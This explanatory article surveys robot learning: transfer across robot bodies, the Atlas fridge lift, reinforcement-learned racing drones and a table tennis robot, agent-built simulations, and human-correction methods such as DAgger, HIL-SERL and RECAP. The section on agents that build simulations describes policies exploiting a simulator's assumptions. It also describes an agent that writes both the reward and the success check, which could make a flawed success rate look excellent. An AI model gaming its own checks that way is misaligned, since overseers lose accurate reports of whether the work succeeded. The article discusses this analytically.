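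A policy can therefore perform a task with movements that its source recordings don't show for that task, so a strong version of the bottleneck argument is wrong. A narrower version still holds, for three reasons.

In these experiments, the model predicted joint positions rather than a shared hand pose, so its output could reflect the particular arm. The team reports that predicting gripper poses had not noticeably improved its earlier models.

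The model had also already trained on data from the large UR5e arms doing other tasks, such as putting a bag in a backpack and organising plastic containers. It most likely learned the goal from the other robot's laundry data and how to move the UR5e arms from their data on different tasks, although the experiment doesn't establish this. Ai and colleagues recommend separating this kind of test, a new combination of a familiar task and a familiar robot, from transfer to a robot the model has never encountered.

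The strategies were also new only for those tasks. A person can grip from above or place with one arm, and a teleoperator can demonstrate both.

The first two reasons make the argument less restrictive than it first seemed. A robot needs its own data to use an ability that humans lack, but that data may not have to cover the task in question. Suppose a model is trained on recordings of a robot with an endlessly turning wrist driving screws in one continuous motion, and on videos of people opening jars. It might combine the two and have the robot spin the lid off a jar. None of these studies tried anything like this. It would be a good test because a person could not demonstrate the motion by hand but could easily tell whether the robot had done it.

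*π0.7* also suggests how such combinations might arise. A second model generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, with the target robot in it, and the policy then acted to match them. This improved folding on the large arms. A picture of a half-folded shirt shows the result but lets the policy choose the movement, much as a robot that follows an object's path can choose its own grasp.

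### When data from other robots adds little

Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, tested which data from other robots helps. They started from π0.5, gave it 50 demonstrations per task on the target robot, in situations different from the test, and added recordings from other robots in varying combinations. Some recordings formed pairs, in which two robots did the same task with the same objects in the same layout and moved similarly. They used dynamic time warping to match the movements. They kept the model and the training method the same, so only the choice of recordings differed.

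More variety in the robots' camera angles and appearance raised success by an average of 17 percentage points. More variety in arm and gripper shape raised success only from 42% to 44%, but for these differences paired recordings beat unpaired ones by an average of 23 points. A new camera angle changes only the policy's input, while a different arm changes which actions the policy should take, and unpaired recordings contain little information about how one robot's actions correspond to another's.

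On real robots, adding paired recordings to the Open X-Embodiment data raised success by an average of at least 22.5%. The effect was larger with an older dataset from a single type of robot. Policies trained only on that dataset failed every time on other robots, but with paired recordings added, they put a toy strawberry in a pot in up to 75% of attempts and stacked blocks in up to 65%.

The small change from 42% to 44% is weaker evidence against scale than it looks, because even the most varied simulated source data came from only three arms, all with two-finger grippers. However, π0.5 had already had the broad pretraining that made human video useful to Kareer and colleagues, and adding pairs still made a large difference.

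Sridhar and colleagues also had trouble transferring policies to new grippers. They trained a model to predict both the robot's actions and the path its gripper would trace across the camera image. This path looks similar for most robots, and predicting it improved transfer. Policies trained on plenty of data from other robots often matched policies trained on a smaller set from the target robot if the other robots' data included the same gripper, but lagged far behind if it didn't.

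### When it does harm

Training on data from other bodies can also make a robot perform worse, which researchers call negative transfer. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026) found a severe example with 16 simulated walking robots: nine with four legs, six with two and one with six. They used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts, both good and bad, and their rewards. The table shows the average reward each robot earned for walking forwards.

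| Robot | Expert data, trained alone | Expert data, trained together | 70% poor data, trained alone | 70% poor data, trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 (four legs) | 53.5 | 53.5 | 13.8 | 52.4 |
| Unitree H1 (two legs) | 54.1 | 53.4 | 54.5 | 6.0 |
| Unitree G1 (two legs) | 79.1 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 0.9 |

Pooling data across robots made almost no difference when the data came from experts. When the data was mostly poor, pooling greatly improved the performance of several of the four-legged robots but severely hurt that of two humanoids that had learned well alone.

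Abe and colleagues explain this by conflicting gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a robot's data pushes the model's parameters. For robots i and j with gradients gᵢ and gⱼ, they measure agreement by

C = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖)

which is 1 when the two push the same way and −1 when they push in opposite directions. Suppose one robot's gradient is (1, 0) and another's is (−0.8, 0.6), so that C = −0.8. Their sum is (0.2, 0.6), and the first robot makes only a fifth of the progress in its own direction that it would have made alone. If most of the other robots pull the same way, it may go backwards.

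Conflicts became more common with more poor data and more varied robots, and agreement tended to be higher between robots with similar bodies. But the explanation is probably incomplete. The strong correlation between agreement and benefit covers only the six robots whose reward changed by more than 10. ANYmal B, a four-legged robot, had the lowest average agreement of all 16 but lost almost no reward.

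Grouping robots by a detailed measure of their joints, proportions and motors, then updating the policy for one group at a time, raised the average reward from 37.6 to 52.0. Part of that gain came from the extra updates, since ordinary training with the same number of updates reached 44.2. Grouping the robots intuitively, mostly by number of legs, gave slightly worse results than not grouping them.

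These results all come from reinforcement learning in simulation, so they don't show that behaviour cloning on good demonstrations carries the same risk. The expert-data columns suggest that it may not.

### More bodies, or better-matched data?

Ai and colleagues argue most explicitly for scale. They accept that engineered correspondences, such as a shared hand pose, bring quick practical gains, but expect them to limit progress in the long run, as hand-designed features did in computer vision. They propose increasing the number of different bodies as deliberately as researchers now increase the number of tasks. Existing datasets contain on the order of a hundred bodies, and simulation could supply far more. They cite work on walking robots in which adding bodies improved generalisation more than adding data from the same bodies, and in which policies trained in simulation worked on unfamiliar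 robots without further data.

That last result is an exception to the idea that a robot must supply its own data. A policy that has practised with hundreds of leg lengths may cope with a new one. But this works only when the new body differs in degree from the bodies in training, not when it has an ability that no other robot has.

Such a policy also needs to know which body it is controlling. Ai and colleagues point out that two robots can look alike on camera but respond differently to the same command, so they suggest giving the model a description of the robot or letting it infer one from the results of recent commands. A description alone isn't enough, since the policy that failed on the two humanoids received each robot's size, mass and link lengths.

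Domae and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that success rates leave out the work of getting a shared model to run on a particular robot, such as calibrating it, matching its controller and making contact stable. They sorted 21 methods by the stage where most of this work remained, and for every method that stage came before safe stopping and recovery. They consider it an open question which of these gaps more data will close.

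The evidence so far fits a combination of the two views better than either alone. Human recordings helped only after broad pretraining, which supports the case for scale. But the recordings were also closely matched to the robot data. People repeated the robot's kind of task in the style of a teleoperator, and the team mixed these recordings in equal parts with the most similar robot data. Variety seems to help most with a policy's perception and goals, and matched data with how a particular body should move.

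This is a disadvantage for robots with unusual abilities, because few other bodies resemble theirs. The two humanoids did badly in a collection made up mostly of four-legged robots. Even fewer robots would resemble a humanoid whose joints turn without limit, and no person could copy that rotation to record the human half of a human-robot pair.

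## Movements no person can demonstrate: the Atlas humanoid and a racing drone

In 2025, the robotics company Boston Dynamics trained its humanoid, Atlas, by having operators demonstrate tasks with their own bodies for the robot to copy. In May 2026, a newer version of Atlas, trained very differently, turned its torso 180 degrees, squatted to lift a mini-fridge and carried it to an engineer. Nobody could have demonstrated that half-turn, because a person can't turn their torso backwards while their hips point forwards. Both accounts come from the company, and neither gives a success rate.

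### An operator with the robot's own view

Boston Dynamics built the 2025 system with Toyota Research Institute. The operator wore a virtual-reality headset, held controllers and had trackers on the chest and both feet. Moving a hand by a centimetre moved the robot's hand by a centimetre. The robot's feet followed the operator's too, so the operator could make the robot take a wide stance and bend both knees to reach into a tote on the floor.

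The headset showed a stereoscopic view from the cameras in Atlas's head, while overlays and vibrating controllers conveyed touch and other sensor readings. The company says operators had "access to the same information as the policy", which received camera images, proprioception and a written instruction. That access avoids the problem with the radar robots, whose operators may not have known what the sensor showed.

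Early policies failed when a part fell on the floor or a bin lid closed. Operators demonstrated how to recover, and the team retrained the policy without changing the algorithm. The company summarizes the method as "if you can demonstrate it, the robot can learn it".

The robot can also move faster than its operator did. The policy predicts 48 actions at a time, covering 1.6 seconds, and when each should happen. Software can compress those timings. At double speed, the same actions take 0.8 seconds. Boston Dynamics reports that policies ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the demonstrations without a significant loss of performance, but that the physics of some tasks rules this out.

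Speeding up a movement doesn't change its path, and one-to-one tracking limits which paths the operator can record. If the robot's chest follows the operator's chest, the operator can't record the half-turn at the waist. An operator with a dial for the waist could command that turn, so the limit comes partly from the controls. But coordinating a whole-body lift with dials would be much harder than demonstrating it by bending down and picking something up.

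### Lifting a fridge from an animation

For the fridge task, Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi, who work on Atlas at Boston Dynamics, started with a simple animation of the robot doing it. An animator can set the waist to any angle the joint allows, even one a person couldn't reach. They say they chose animation to make full use of the robot's "superhuman range of motion".

The animation served as the reference motion, much as a retargeted recording would. The policy earned reward for staying close to it, and for keeping the fridge in the grippers at the right position and angle. Atlas then practised for millions of simulated hours, with many copies running in parallel, while the simulator pushed and pulled the robot and the fridge. It also varied the fridge's weight and location, the floor's friction and the motors' strength. The team tested the result on the real robot and used the data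 to adjust the training.

An animation shows where the limbs should go but not how hard they should push. The policy had to learn that through practice, using proprioception to sense how heavy the fridge was and how it had settled against the torso and arms.

The simulated fridges weighed 50 to 70 pounds (23 to 32 kilograms). The real robot carried one that weighed more than 100 pounds (45 kilograms), with loose objects shifting inside. This suggests that the policy responds to the load instead of replaying a fixed lift. Rodriguez and colleagues don't report how many lifts failed, so it's hard to say how reliably it does this.

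The person now imagines the movement instead of performing it, so the movement is no longer limited by what a human body can do, but it is still limited by what the animator can think of. Because the reward favours staying close to the animation, the policy can adapt the lift to a heavier fridge, but training is unlikely to produce a very different lift, such as one where the robot rests the fridge on its thighs halfway up.

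### A drone that learned without a pilot

A reward without a reference motion lets the robot find its own way of moving. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a racing drone called Swift with such a reward. Racing drones fly through square gates in a fixed order. Human pilots steer them by remote control while watching video from an onboard camera.

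Swift learned without demonstrations. Champion pilots could have demonstrated the course, but a policy cloned from them would also have copied their racing lines and late reactions.

Swift, the racing drone, has a camera and an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. Software combines the two to track the drone's movement, but small errors build up. To correct these errors, a neural network finds the corners of the gates in the camera image, and a map of the track gives the gates' positions. A Kalman filter then merges the results, giving more weight to the more reliable estimates.

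The policy receives 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate, and 4 for its previous command. It outputs the total thrust and three turning rates, the same commands a pilot gives.

Swift can sense the drone's acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel, and it reacts faster than a pilot. But its camera takes 30 images a second, while the pilots' cameras take 120.

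**Reward.** At each time step t, the drone earns

rₜ = λ₁(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) + λ₂ exp(λ₃ δₜ⁴) + r_smooth − r_crash

Here dₜ is the distance to the centre of the next gate, and δₜ is the angle between the camera's line of sight and that gate. The first term rewards getting closer to the gate, the second rewards keeping it in view, and the third favours smooth commands. The last term is 5 if the drone hits a gate or leaves the permitted area, which also ends the attempt, and 0 otherwise. The λs are constants that the engineers chose.

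The reward has no term for speed. If two gates are 10 metres apart, the first term adds up to about 10λ₁ between them whether the drone takes half a second or five seconds. A faster drone still collects more reward overall, because each simulated attempt has 1,500 steps and it passes more gates in that time. Kaufmann and colleagues added the term that rewards pointing the camera at the gate because seeing the gate improves the drone's estimate of where it is.

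**Simulation.** A hundred simulated drones practised in parallel for a total of 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

To correct the simulator, the team then flew the policy on the real track for about 50 seconds while an external motion-capture system measured the drone's exact position. They compared these measurements with the drone's own position estimates, and its real accelerations with the simulated ones. They added models of both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

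Without this correction, three alternative methods could not complete a single lap in simulated tests with realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors. They improved when given the same model of the sensor errors, but only Swift's method completed the track reliably.

### Did it beat the champions?

Swift raced three champions, who had a week to practise on the track.

| Pilot | Title | Races | Swift's wins |
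|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | Twice MultiGP International Open World Cup champion | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | Three times Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races. A drone exactly as good as its opponents would win at least that many about one time in five, so the record shows that Swift was at champion level but not that it was better than the human pilots. Its times are stronger evidence that it was better. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than any pilot's, and over hundreds of laps its lap times were lower on average and varied less.

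Swift also turned more tightly than the pilots in the split-S, a half-loop that dives through one gate and back through another below it. This made it faster overall, although the pilots were faster at the start and the end. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that pilots plan about one gate ahead, whereas reinforcement learning can accept a slow entry to get a faster exit later.

### Faster drones and a table tennis robot

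Swift needed motion capture during training, but the organisers of an April 2025 race in Abu Dhabi prohibited it and gave every team the same kind of single-camera drone. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone that won both the main time trial and a knockout tournament against human pilots. It reached about 100 km/h. The system in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), which used a separate path planner, reached 43.2 km/h in the same time trial.

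MonoRace's policy sets the speed of each motor directly, 500 times a second. A pilot's commands go through a controller that decides what each motor does, so the policy can take actions that no pilot can command or demonstrate.

The drone knocked out three world champions in a row, but not always by beating them to the finish. It finished in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, but its opponents have no recorded finishing times in those races, and neither side has one in the final. The fastest time any of the three pilots recorded in the tournament was 19.71 seconds, so the drone was clearly quicker over a full run. *Science Robotics* published the work in October 2026, as 张 (2026) reported in *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*.

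Table tennis is harder to specify because the task changes with each of the opponent's shots. AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) reports that Sony AI's robot Ace learned to rally by reinforcement learning in simulation and measures the ball's spin in real time. In April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony’s AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*.

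Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that a year later, between February and April 2026, Ace won at least one match against seven of eight professionals. Only some of the matches had external umpires. In those, Ace won every match against Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th among women, and Miu Hirano, a former world number five. It won half its matches against one male professional and a third against another.

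People taught Ace mainly by playing against it. The team added shots from these matches to the simulated practice, and as the shots got faster, Ace had less time to react. Engineers then added a reward that increased with the arm's freedom to move at the moment of the hit and with the time between the bounce and the hit. The reward decreased with the distance the robot's base moved during that time. Getting into position early was the best way to increase this reward. Hirano, who had not been told about the reward, remarked that the robot moves ahead quickly, stops and then hits, which makes its shots hard to predict.

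People could perform some of the movements that are missing from human recordings. Nature Asia reports that Kinjiro Nakamura, a former Olympic player, thought one of the robot Ace's shots was impossible until he saw Ace play it. He then believed people could learn it too.

### What a reward leaves out

A demonstration includes preferences that nobody has to put into words. An operator carrying a fridge will avoid dropping it on someone's foot without being told to. When a reward is the only description of good behaviour, nothing in training makes the robot respect preferences that the reward omits.

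Swift's reward does not take the opponent into account. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the drone pushes for the fastest expected time "no matter what", so it may risk too much when ahead and too little when behind. Human pilots slow down when they have a clear lead. The table compares two made-up policies against an opponent that always finishes. One policy finishes in 16 seconds but crashes in 30% of races, and the other finishes in 18 seconds and crashes in 2%.

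| Opponent's time | Fast policy wins | Careful policy wins |
|---|---|---|
| 17 seconds | 70% | 0% |
| 20 seconds | 70% | 98% |

The better policy depends on the opponent, but a reward that leaves out the opponent will favour the same policy regardless. Of Swift's ten losses in the real races, four came from hitting the other drone, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower.

Bahnam and colleagues trained several policies with different rewards and different amounts of variation in the simulator, then chose among them by testing. The most reliable policy completed 88.4% of its 43 flights, with a best time of about 23 seconds. The policy that won the main time trial completed five of its seven flights. The team raced its fastest policy against the human pilots in the semi-final and final.

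Like Swift, their drone had no way to detect other drones. In a race with four drones, it took off first, caught up with the slower ones and flew into one of them, finishing third. A penalty for collisions would not have been enough to fix this, because the drone could at most have learned to fly in a way that made collisions less likely on average.

An inaccurate simulator can also cause bad behaviour, even when the reward is good. MonoRace's simulated lap times closely matched its real ones, but its simulated crash rates were less accurate because the simulator left out errors in the vision system. A simulator that predicts a policy's speed well can therefore still be a poor guide to its safety.

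An animation limits surprises, because the robot must roughly follow a movement that a person has approved, but it doesn't rule them out. None of the rewards that Rodriguez and colleagues describe for the fridge concerns damage. A policy could follow the animation perfectly while squeezing the fridge hard enough to bend something inside it, and people watching the video would see nothing wrong.

Racing and table tennis are unusually well suited to training with rewards because their rules already define success. Most work has no built-in measure of success, so engineers sometimes train a model of human judgement and use it as the reward, which creates other problems.

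### Agents that build the simulation

Writing a simulator and a reward for each task takes skilled engineers a lot of time, and AI agents are starting to do it for them. One such agent, Cléo (December 2026), builds simulations and trains robot policies without task-specific demonstrations.

*Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) describes how this approach works in research by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and their collaborators. For example, if a robot arm has to drop a syringe into a disposal box, a coding agent sets up the scene and writes the reward. It can then generate dozens of differently shaped boxes and rewrite the reward when the arm fails.

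O'Shei sees this as a way to get initial policies with few resources, but warns that it solves the shortage of data by making the policies harder to evaluate. The robot learns to exploit the simulation's assumptions, which may not match the friction, loose gears and noisy sensors of a real arm.

The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes a related project, ENPIRE, in which the agents run a policy on real robots, check the result and improve the next attempt. Before this loop starts, the agent sets up safety limits, an automatic reset and an automatic check for success, with some feedback from people. A fleet of eight robots reached up to 99% success on difficult manipulation tasks.

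Practising on real robots avoids errors in the simulated physics, but not errors in the check for success. In the syringe task, if the agent counts any syringe below the rim of the box as a success, one wedged in the opening with its needle pointing up might pass. If the same agent wrote both the reward and the check, it may have made the same mistake in both, and the success rate would look excellent. A person can then help most by testing the result independently, for example by looking in the box.

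### Should robots be built like people?

These methods are relevant to a dispute over how closely robots should resemble people. Engineers can keep a robot's body close to the human one so that recordings of human movement can be used to train it, or they can give it abilities people lack and train it in other ways.

The best argument for staying close to human movement is that human recordings cover a very wide range of everyday tasks, while the fridge lift needed its own animation and rewards and took weeks of work. Boston Dynamics says the training process with demonstrations is the same for stacking blocks and folding a T-shirt. Nobody has to define a well-folded T-shirt in code or simulate the cloth accurately. The PrimeU robot, built to human proportions, could learn tasks from converted human recordings alone.

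Human data can also make a robot's movement more varied. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, table tennis teams used the same model of robot, 1.73 metres tall. In *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* (Zhang, 2026), the leader of the University of Hong Kong team said the aim was to make it play more like a human. The Beijing News reported in *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026) that his team recorded over 100 hours of coaches and professional players. He said his team's robot moved its feet and returned the ball in varied ways, while some other teams' robots barely moved their legs.

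That team lost the final 2–0 to a joint team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The winners had developed their system on a robot arm that slid along a rail, and moving it to the humanoid took about ten days. Playing like a human was evidently not the only way to play well, though this was only one match. The robots also saw differently from humans, relying on ten cameras around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).

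One reason to build robots that exceed the human body is performance. A drone has no human counterpart, and a robot carrying a fridge can turn at the waist instead of shuffling its feet. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the human form has clear value but argue for "strategic departures from it". Atlas's joints can turn without limit because no cables cross them, and its maker says such cables are a key cause of hardware failures. The robot's feet are the same front and back because it walks equally well in both directions.

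The new Atlas uses only two types of motor unit for its body, and both are easy to simulate accurately. Boston Dynamics says this is much of the reason the robot's simulated and real behaviour match closely. A robot body that differs from a human one can therefore be easier to train in simulation, even though recordings of human movement may fit it less well.

Whether simulated practice or human data matters more depends on the task. Simulated practice works well when engineers can model the physics and state the goal, as they can for racing. It also works for walking. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* describes how the company Figure used millions of simulated attempts to train its humanoid to walk. The case for human data is much stronger for laundry, because cloth is hard to simulate and the standard for a good result is hard to state.

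A robot can learn from both human demonstrations and reinforcement learning. Atlas has two arms, two legs and a head, so an operator can control it by moving naturally. Its joints can turn further than the operator's, but the demonstrations never use that extra range. Boston Dynamics lists using reinforcement learning to improve demonstration-trained models among its next steps. A policy could then start from an operator's way of carrying a box and learn a quicker one, such as turning at the waist, provided that the simulator is accurate and the reward doesn't penalise the robot for moving unlike a person.

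## Human takeovers as corrections for learning robots

A robot trained on demonstrations still makes mistakes. When a person takes over to fix one, the recording of the takeover shows what to do in a situation the robot handles badly. Whether the robot can become better than the person correcting it depends on how training uses that recording.

### Why cloned policies drift

Behaviour cloning trains a policy only on situations the demonstrator got into. A small error can take the robot somewhere the demonstrator never went, where its next action is likely to be worse. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, found a clear example in Super Mario Bros. Their expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right against one. The clone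 often ended up right against an obstacle and got stuck, and more recordings of the same kind didn't help.

The potential damage grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. If the clone picks a different action from the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits, then

J_clone ≤ J_expert + T²ε

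A mistake can happen at any of the T steps and spoil up to T more, so the bound grows with the square of T. On some problems errors do grow this fast, so no better general bound exists.

### Labelling the states the robot reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the robot runs its current policy and an expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken. The robot then trains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. In a kart-racing game with a human expert, plain cloning didn't improve with more laps of data, but with DAgger the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

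If a policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states that the policy itself reaches, the bound becomes

J_policy ≤ J_expert + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With ε at 0.1% and u at 5, a 100-step task has an extra cost of at most 0.5, compared with 10 under the first bound. Doubling the task's length raises these figures to 1 and 40.

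The bound is linear only if u stays small, meaning the expert can recover from the robot's mistakes. If a mistake can't be undone, such as dropping a glass, u may be as large as T, which would make the bound quadratic again. DAgger's guarantee also requires enough rounds of training, a kind of loss function that neural networks generally don't provide, and a policy that can closely match the expert in all the states the robot reaches.

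### The expert has to know the right action

Both bounds compare the robot with the expert, not with the best possible behaviour. If the expert's choices are poor, the bounds guarantee only that the robot's will be about equally poor.

Suppose a gripper with fingertip sensors is holding a paper cup. In half the labelled moments the cup is slipping and the grip should tighten by 1 newton, and in the other half the cup is buckling and the grip should loosen by the same amount. An expert who can see only the back of the gripper has to guess which is happening. A policy trained with squared loss learns the average of those guesses, which is zero, so it leaves the grip unchanged.

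Late labels cause a similar problem. If someone labels a live video with a joystick and each label arrives a third of a second late, the policy learns to do what would have been right a third of a second earlier. Pausing the video would fix the timing, but Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (*HG-DAgger*, 2018) argue that people need feedback from the system they are controlling to choose actions well. Someone labeling video gets no such feedback, because the robot doesn't act on their input.

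Their version, human-gated DAgger, lets the person take over completely and keep control until the robot is safe again. It records the person's actions only during takeovers. On a driving task, it learned faster and more steadily than DAgger. They assumed that the human sees the full situation and the robot only part of it, but the reverse can be true for a robot with radar or touch. They also warn that the method doesn't suit tasks where the expert can't quickly spot and react to danger.

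### Half a metre too late

Suppose a robot arm moves at 1.5 metres per second, the operator takes 0.25 seconds to react, and the video and control links add 0.1 seconds. Before the takeover begins, the arm travels

1.5 × (0.25 + 0.1) ≈ 0.53 metres

If a person needs 0.35 seconds to take over, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels about 0.53 metres before the takeover and another 0.23 metres while braking at 5 metres per second squared. At 0.2 metres per second, it would move only 7 centimetres before the takeover. Takeovers therefore work best on slow robots, and a policy that gets faster as it improves also becomes harder to correct.

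A late takeover also changes what the robot learns. The recording starts half a metre past the mistake, so it shows how to get back from there but not what to do where the arm first went wrong. With an early takeover, much of the recording shows things the robot could already do. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *TimelyDAgger* that the timing of a takeover substantially affects how much a policy improves.

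Their system monitors the internal signals that a VLA passes from its vision-language part to its action part, and requests a human takeover when they differ too much from those in successful demonstrations. It then adjusts the threshold using the expert's first movements. If the expert starts by undoing what the robot just did, the request came too late, and the system will request help sooner next time. If the policy would have done the same as the expert, the system will wait longer. Across 11 simulated tasks, this usually produced better policies than rival methods with the same amount of expert data.

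A robot could in principle ask for help because it senses something its operator can't, such as a cup slipping. But the operator would still need to know what the robot sensed to choose the right correction.

### HIL-SERL: practice with a person on hand

Later systems use takeovers within reinforcement learning. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such system, HIL-SERL, which trains directly on real robot arms.

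For each task, an operator first collects about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell success from failure in camera images, and the robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts to practise. At any moment, the operator can take over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that they push, pull and twist to move the gripper.

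The system stores everything that happens during practice in one dataset, and the demonstrations and takeovers in another. Each training batch draws equally from both, so the takeovers count for more than the robot's own attempts.

The system learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s. Training moves it towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is what the current policy would do there, and γ is slightly less than 1. The policy then shifts towards actions with high Q. It gets no credit for resembling the operator.

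The discount factor γ makes faster success worth more. If γ is 0.98, success after 50 steps is worth 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, and success after 100 steps is worth 0.13. A robot that happens to find a quicker method than the operator's will therefore tend to keep it.

The table compares HIL-SERL with policies that imitated people. For most tasks, the imitating policies used human-gated DAgger with a matched amount of demonstrations and takeovers. For the Jenga and pan tasks, they used only demonstrations.

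| Task | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time, imitation | Time, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 8% | 100% | not given | not given |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |
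| Average of all 12 tasks | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for every task except the timing belt, which took 6. Each single-task figure comes from 100 trials. A policy that fails 3% of the time would complete 100 trials without a failure about one time in 20, so "100%" doesn't mean that the robot never fails, but the gap between the methods is still very large.

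Takeovers mattered a great deal on some tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, success fell to 48% for the memory card and zero for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for the pan. Luo and colleagues didn't use live corrections for the Jenga task because the whip moved too fast for them to be practical. The robot learned the task from 30 demonstrations and its own practice, so robots can learn some movements that are too fast for people to correct.

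### π∗0.6: corrections for a large model

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe how Physical Intelligence combined takeovers and practice to train a large VLA. Their method, RECAP, alternates between collecting a batch of robot attempts and retraining the model. The robot makes some attempts without help, while an expert teleoperator watches others and takes over when needed. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.

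The reward is −1 for every step, with a large penalty at the end of a failed attempt. A second model, the value function V, learns to predict the total reward still to come. For a successful attempt, this is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action measures whether things went better than expected over the next N steps:

A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

Suppose the value function predicts that a shirt will take 100 more steps. If, 50 steps later, it predicts 30 more, the advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20. If it instead predicts 70 more, the advantage is −20.

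The vision-language-action model (VLA) trains on both good and bad actions, each with the text label "positive" or "negative" according to its advantage, or how much better or worse it went than expected. While the robot is working, the model always receives the "positive" label, so it produces the kind of action that went better than expected.

Amin and colleagues labelled every human correction "positive", whatever the value function predicted. RECAP therefore imitates what the operator does during takeovers, and uses the reward mainly to sort the robot's own actions. They say this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. They expect takeovers to fix large mistakes and help the robot find solutions, but not to make it faster.

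The final model completed more than twice as many espressos and varied laundry items per hour as the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, and it failed about half as often. Its success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. It made espresso for 13 hours straight.

For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 attempts without help and 360 with takeovers. The hourly rate of boxes assembled fell after the first round but was double the starting rate after the second. Because each round mixed both kinds of attempt, the result can't show how much of the gain came from the takeovers.

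Two laundry tests used no takeovers. In one, the robot's output of folded T-shirts and shorts rose by 50% over two rounds. In the other, a fold counted as a success only if the collar faced up, which the robot had often got wrong. The robot reached 97% success in that test.

### How a robot can become better than its corrector

In both systems, a takeover can bring the robot to a state it would rarely reach alone, such as holding a memory card lined up with its slot. From there, the robot tries its own variations and keeps those that earn more reward, so it can learn to insert the card faster than the operator ever has.

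This also changes what the robot can learn when the operator lacks one of its senses. Suppose the radar robot faces two closed boxes, and the operator takes over and opens one at random. If the robot is trained to copy the operator, it learns to guess. Under HIL-SERL's method, only opening the right box leads to a reward, so the robot can learn from the same guesses which radar readings go with which box. RECAP would label right and wrong guesses alike "positive" and could learn the right rule only from the robot's own attempts. Nobody has run this experiment, but HIL-SERL's policies could already receive force readings, which a SpaceMouse doesn't let the operator feel.

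Finding new movements is harder. Suppose a robot with an endlessly turning wrist has learned to unscrew a jar lid in four turns of 90 degrees. Turning slightly further each time saves no regrips until each turn reaches 120 degrees, when three turns are enough. Small random variations may never get that far. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robot's exploration is basic and relies on randomness and people to find new solutions. Here, an operator could help by keeping a SpaceMouse twisted to command a continuous turn, which their own wrist can't make.

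### What then depends on the reward

HIL-SERL's classifier was usually more than 95% accurate, and the team collected extra examples to correct its errors. But it judged only from images, so a card that looked fully inserted could count as a success even if the robot had damaged its contacts. Luo and colleagues had a good independent check for such damage, which was that the computer booted after the robot assembled the motherboard.

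RECAP relies on people to label attempts, so those people need to perceive what makes an attempt good. The collar test shows how much the definition of success matters, because the robot learned to get the collar right once the labels required it.

A reward that lets the robot discard an operator's bad habits can also make it discard good ones. Suppose an operator keeps taking over because the robot handles a cup too roughly. If rough handling is faster and the reward classifier can't detect the dents, HIL-SERL will train the robot to handle the cup roughly despite the corrections. RECAP would train it to copy the operator's gentler movements, but also any clumsy ones.

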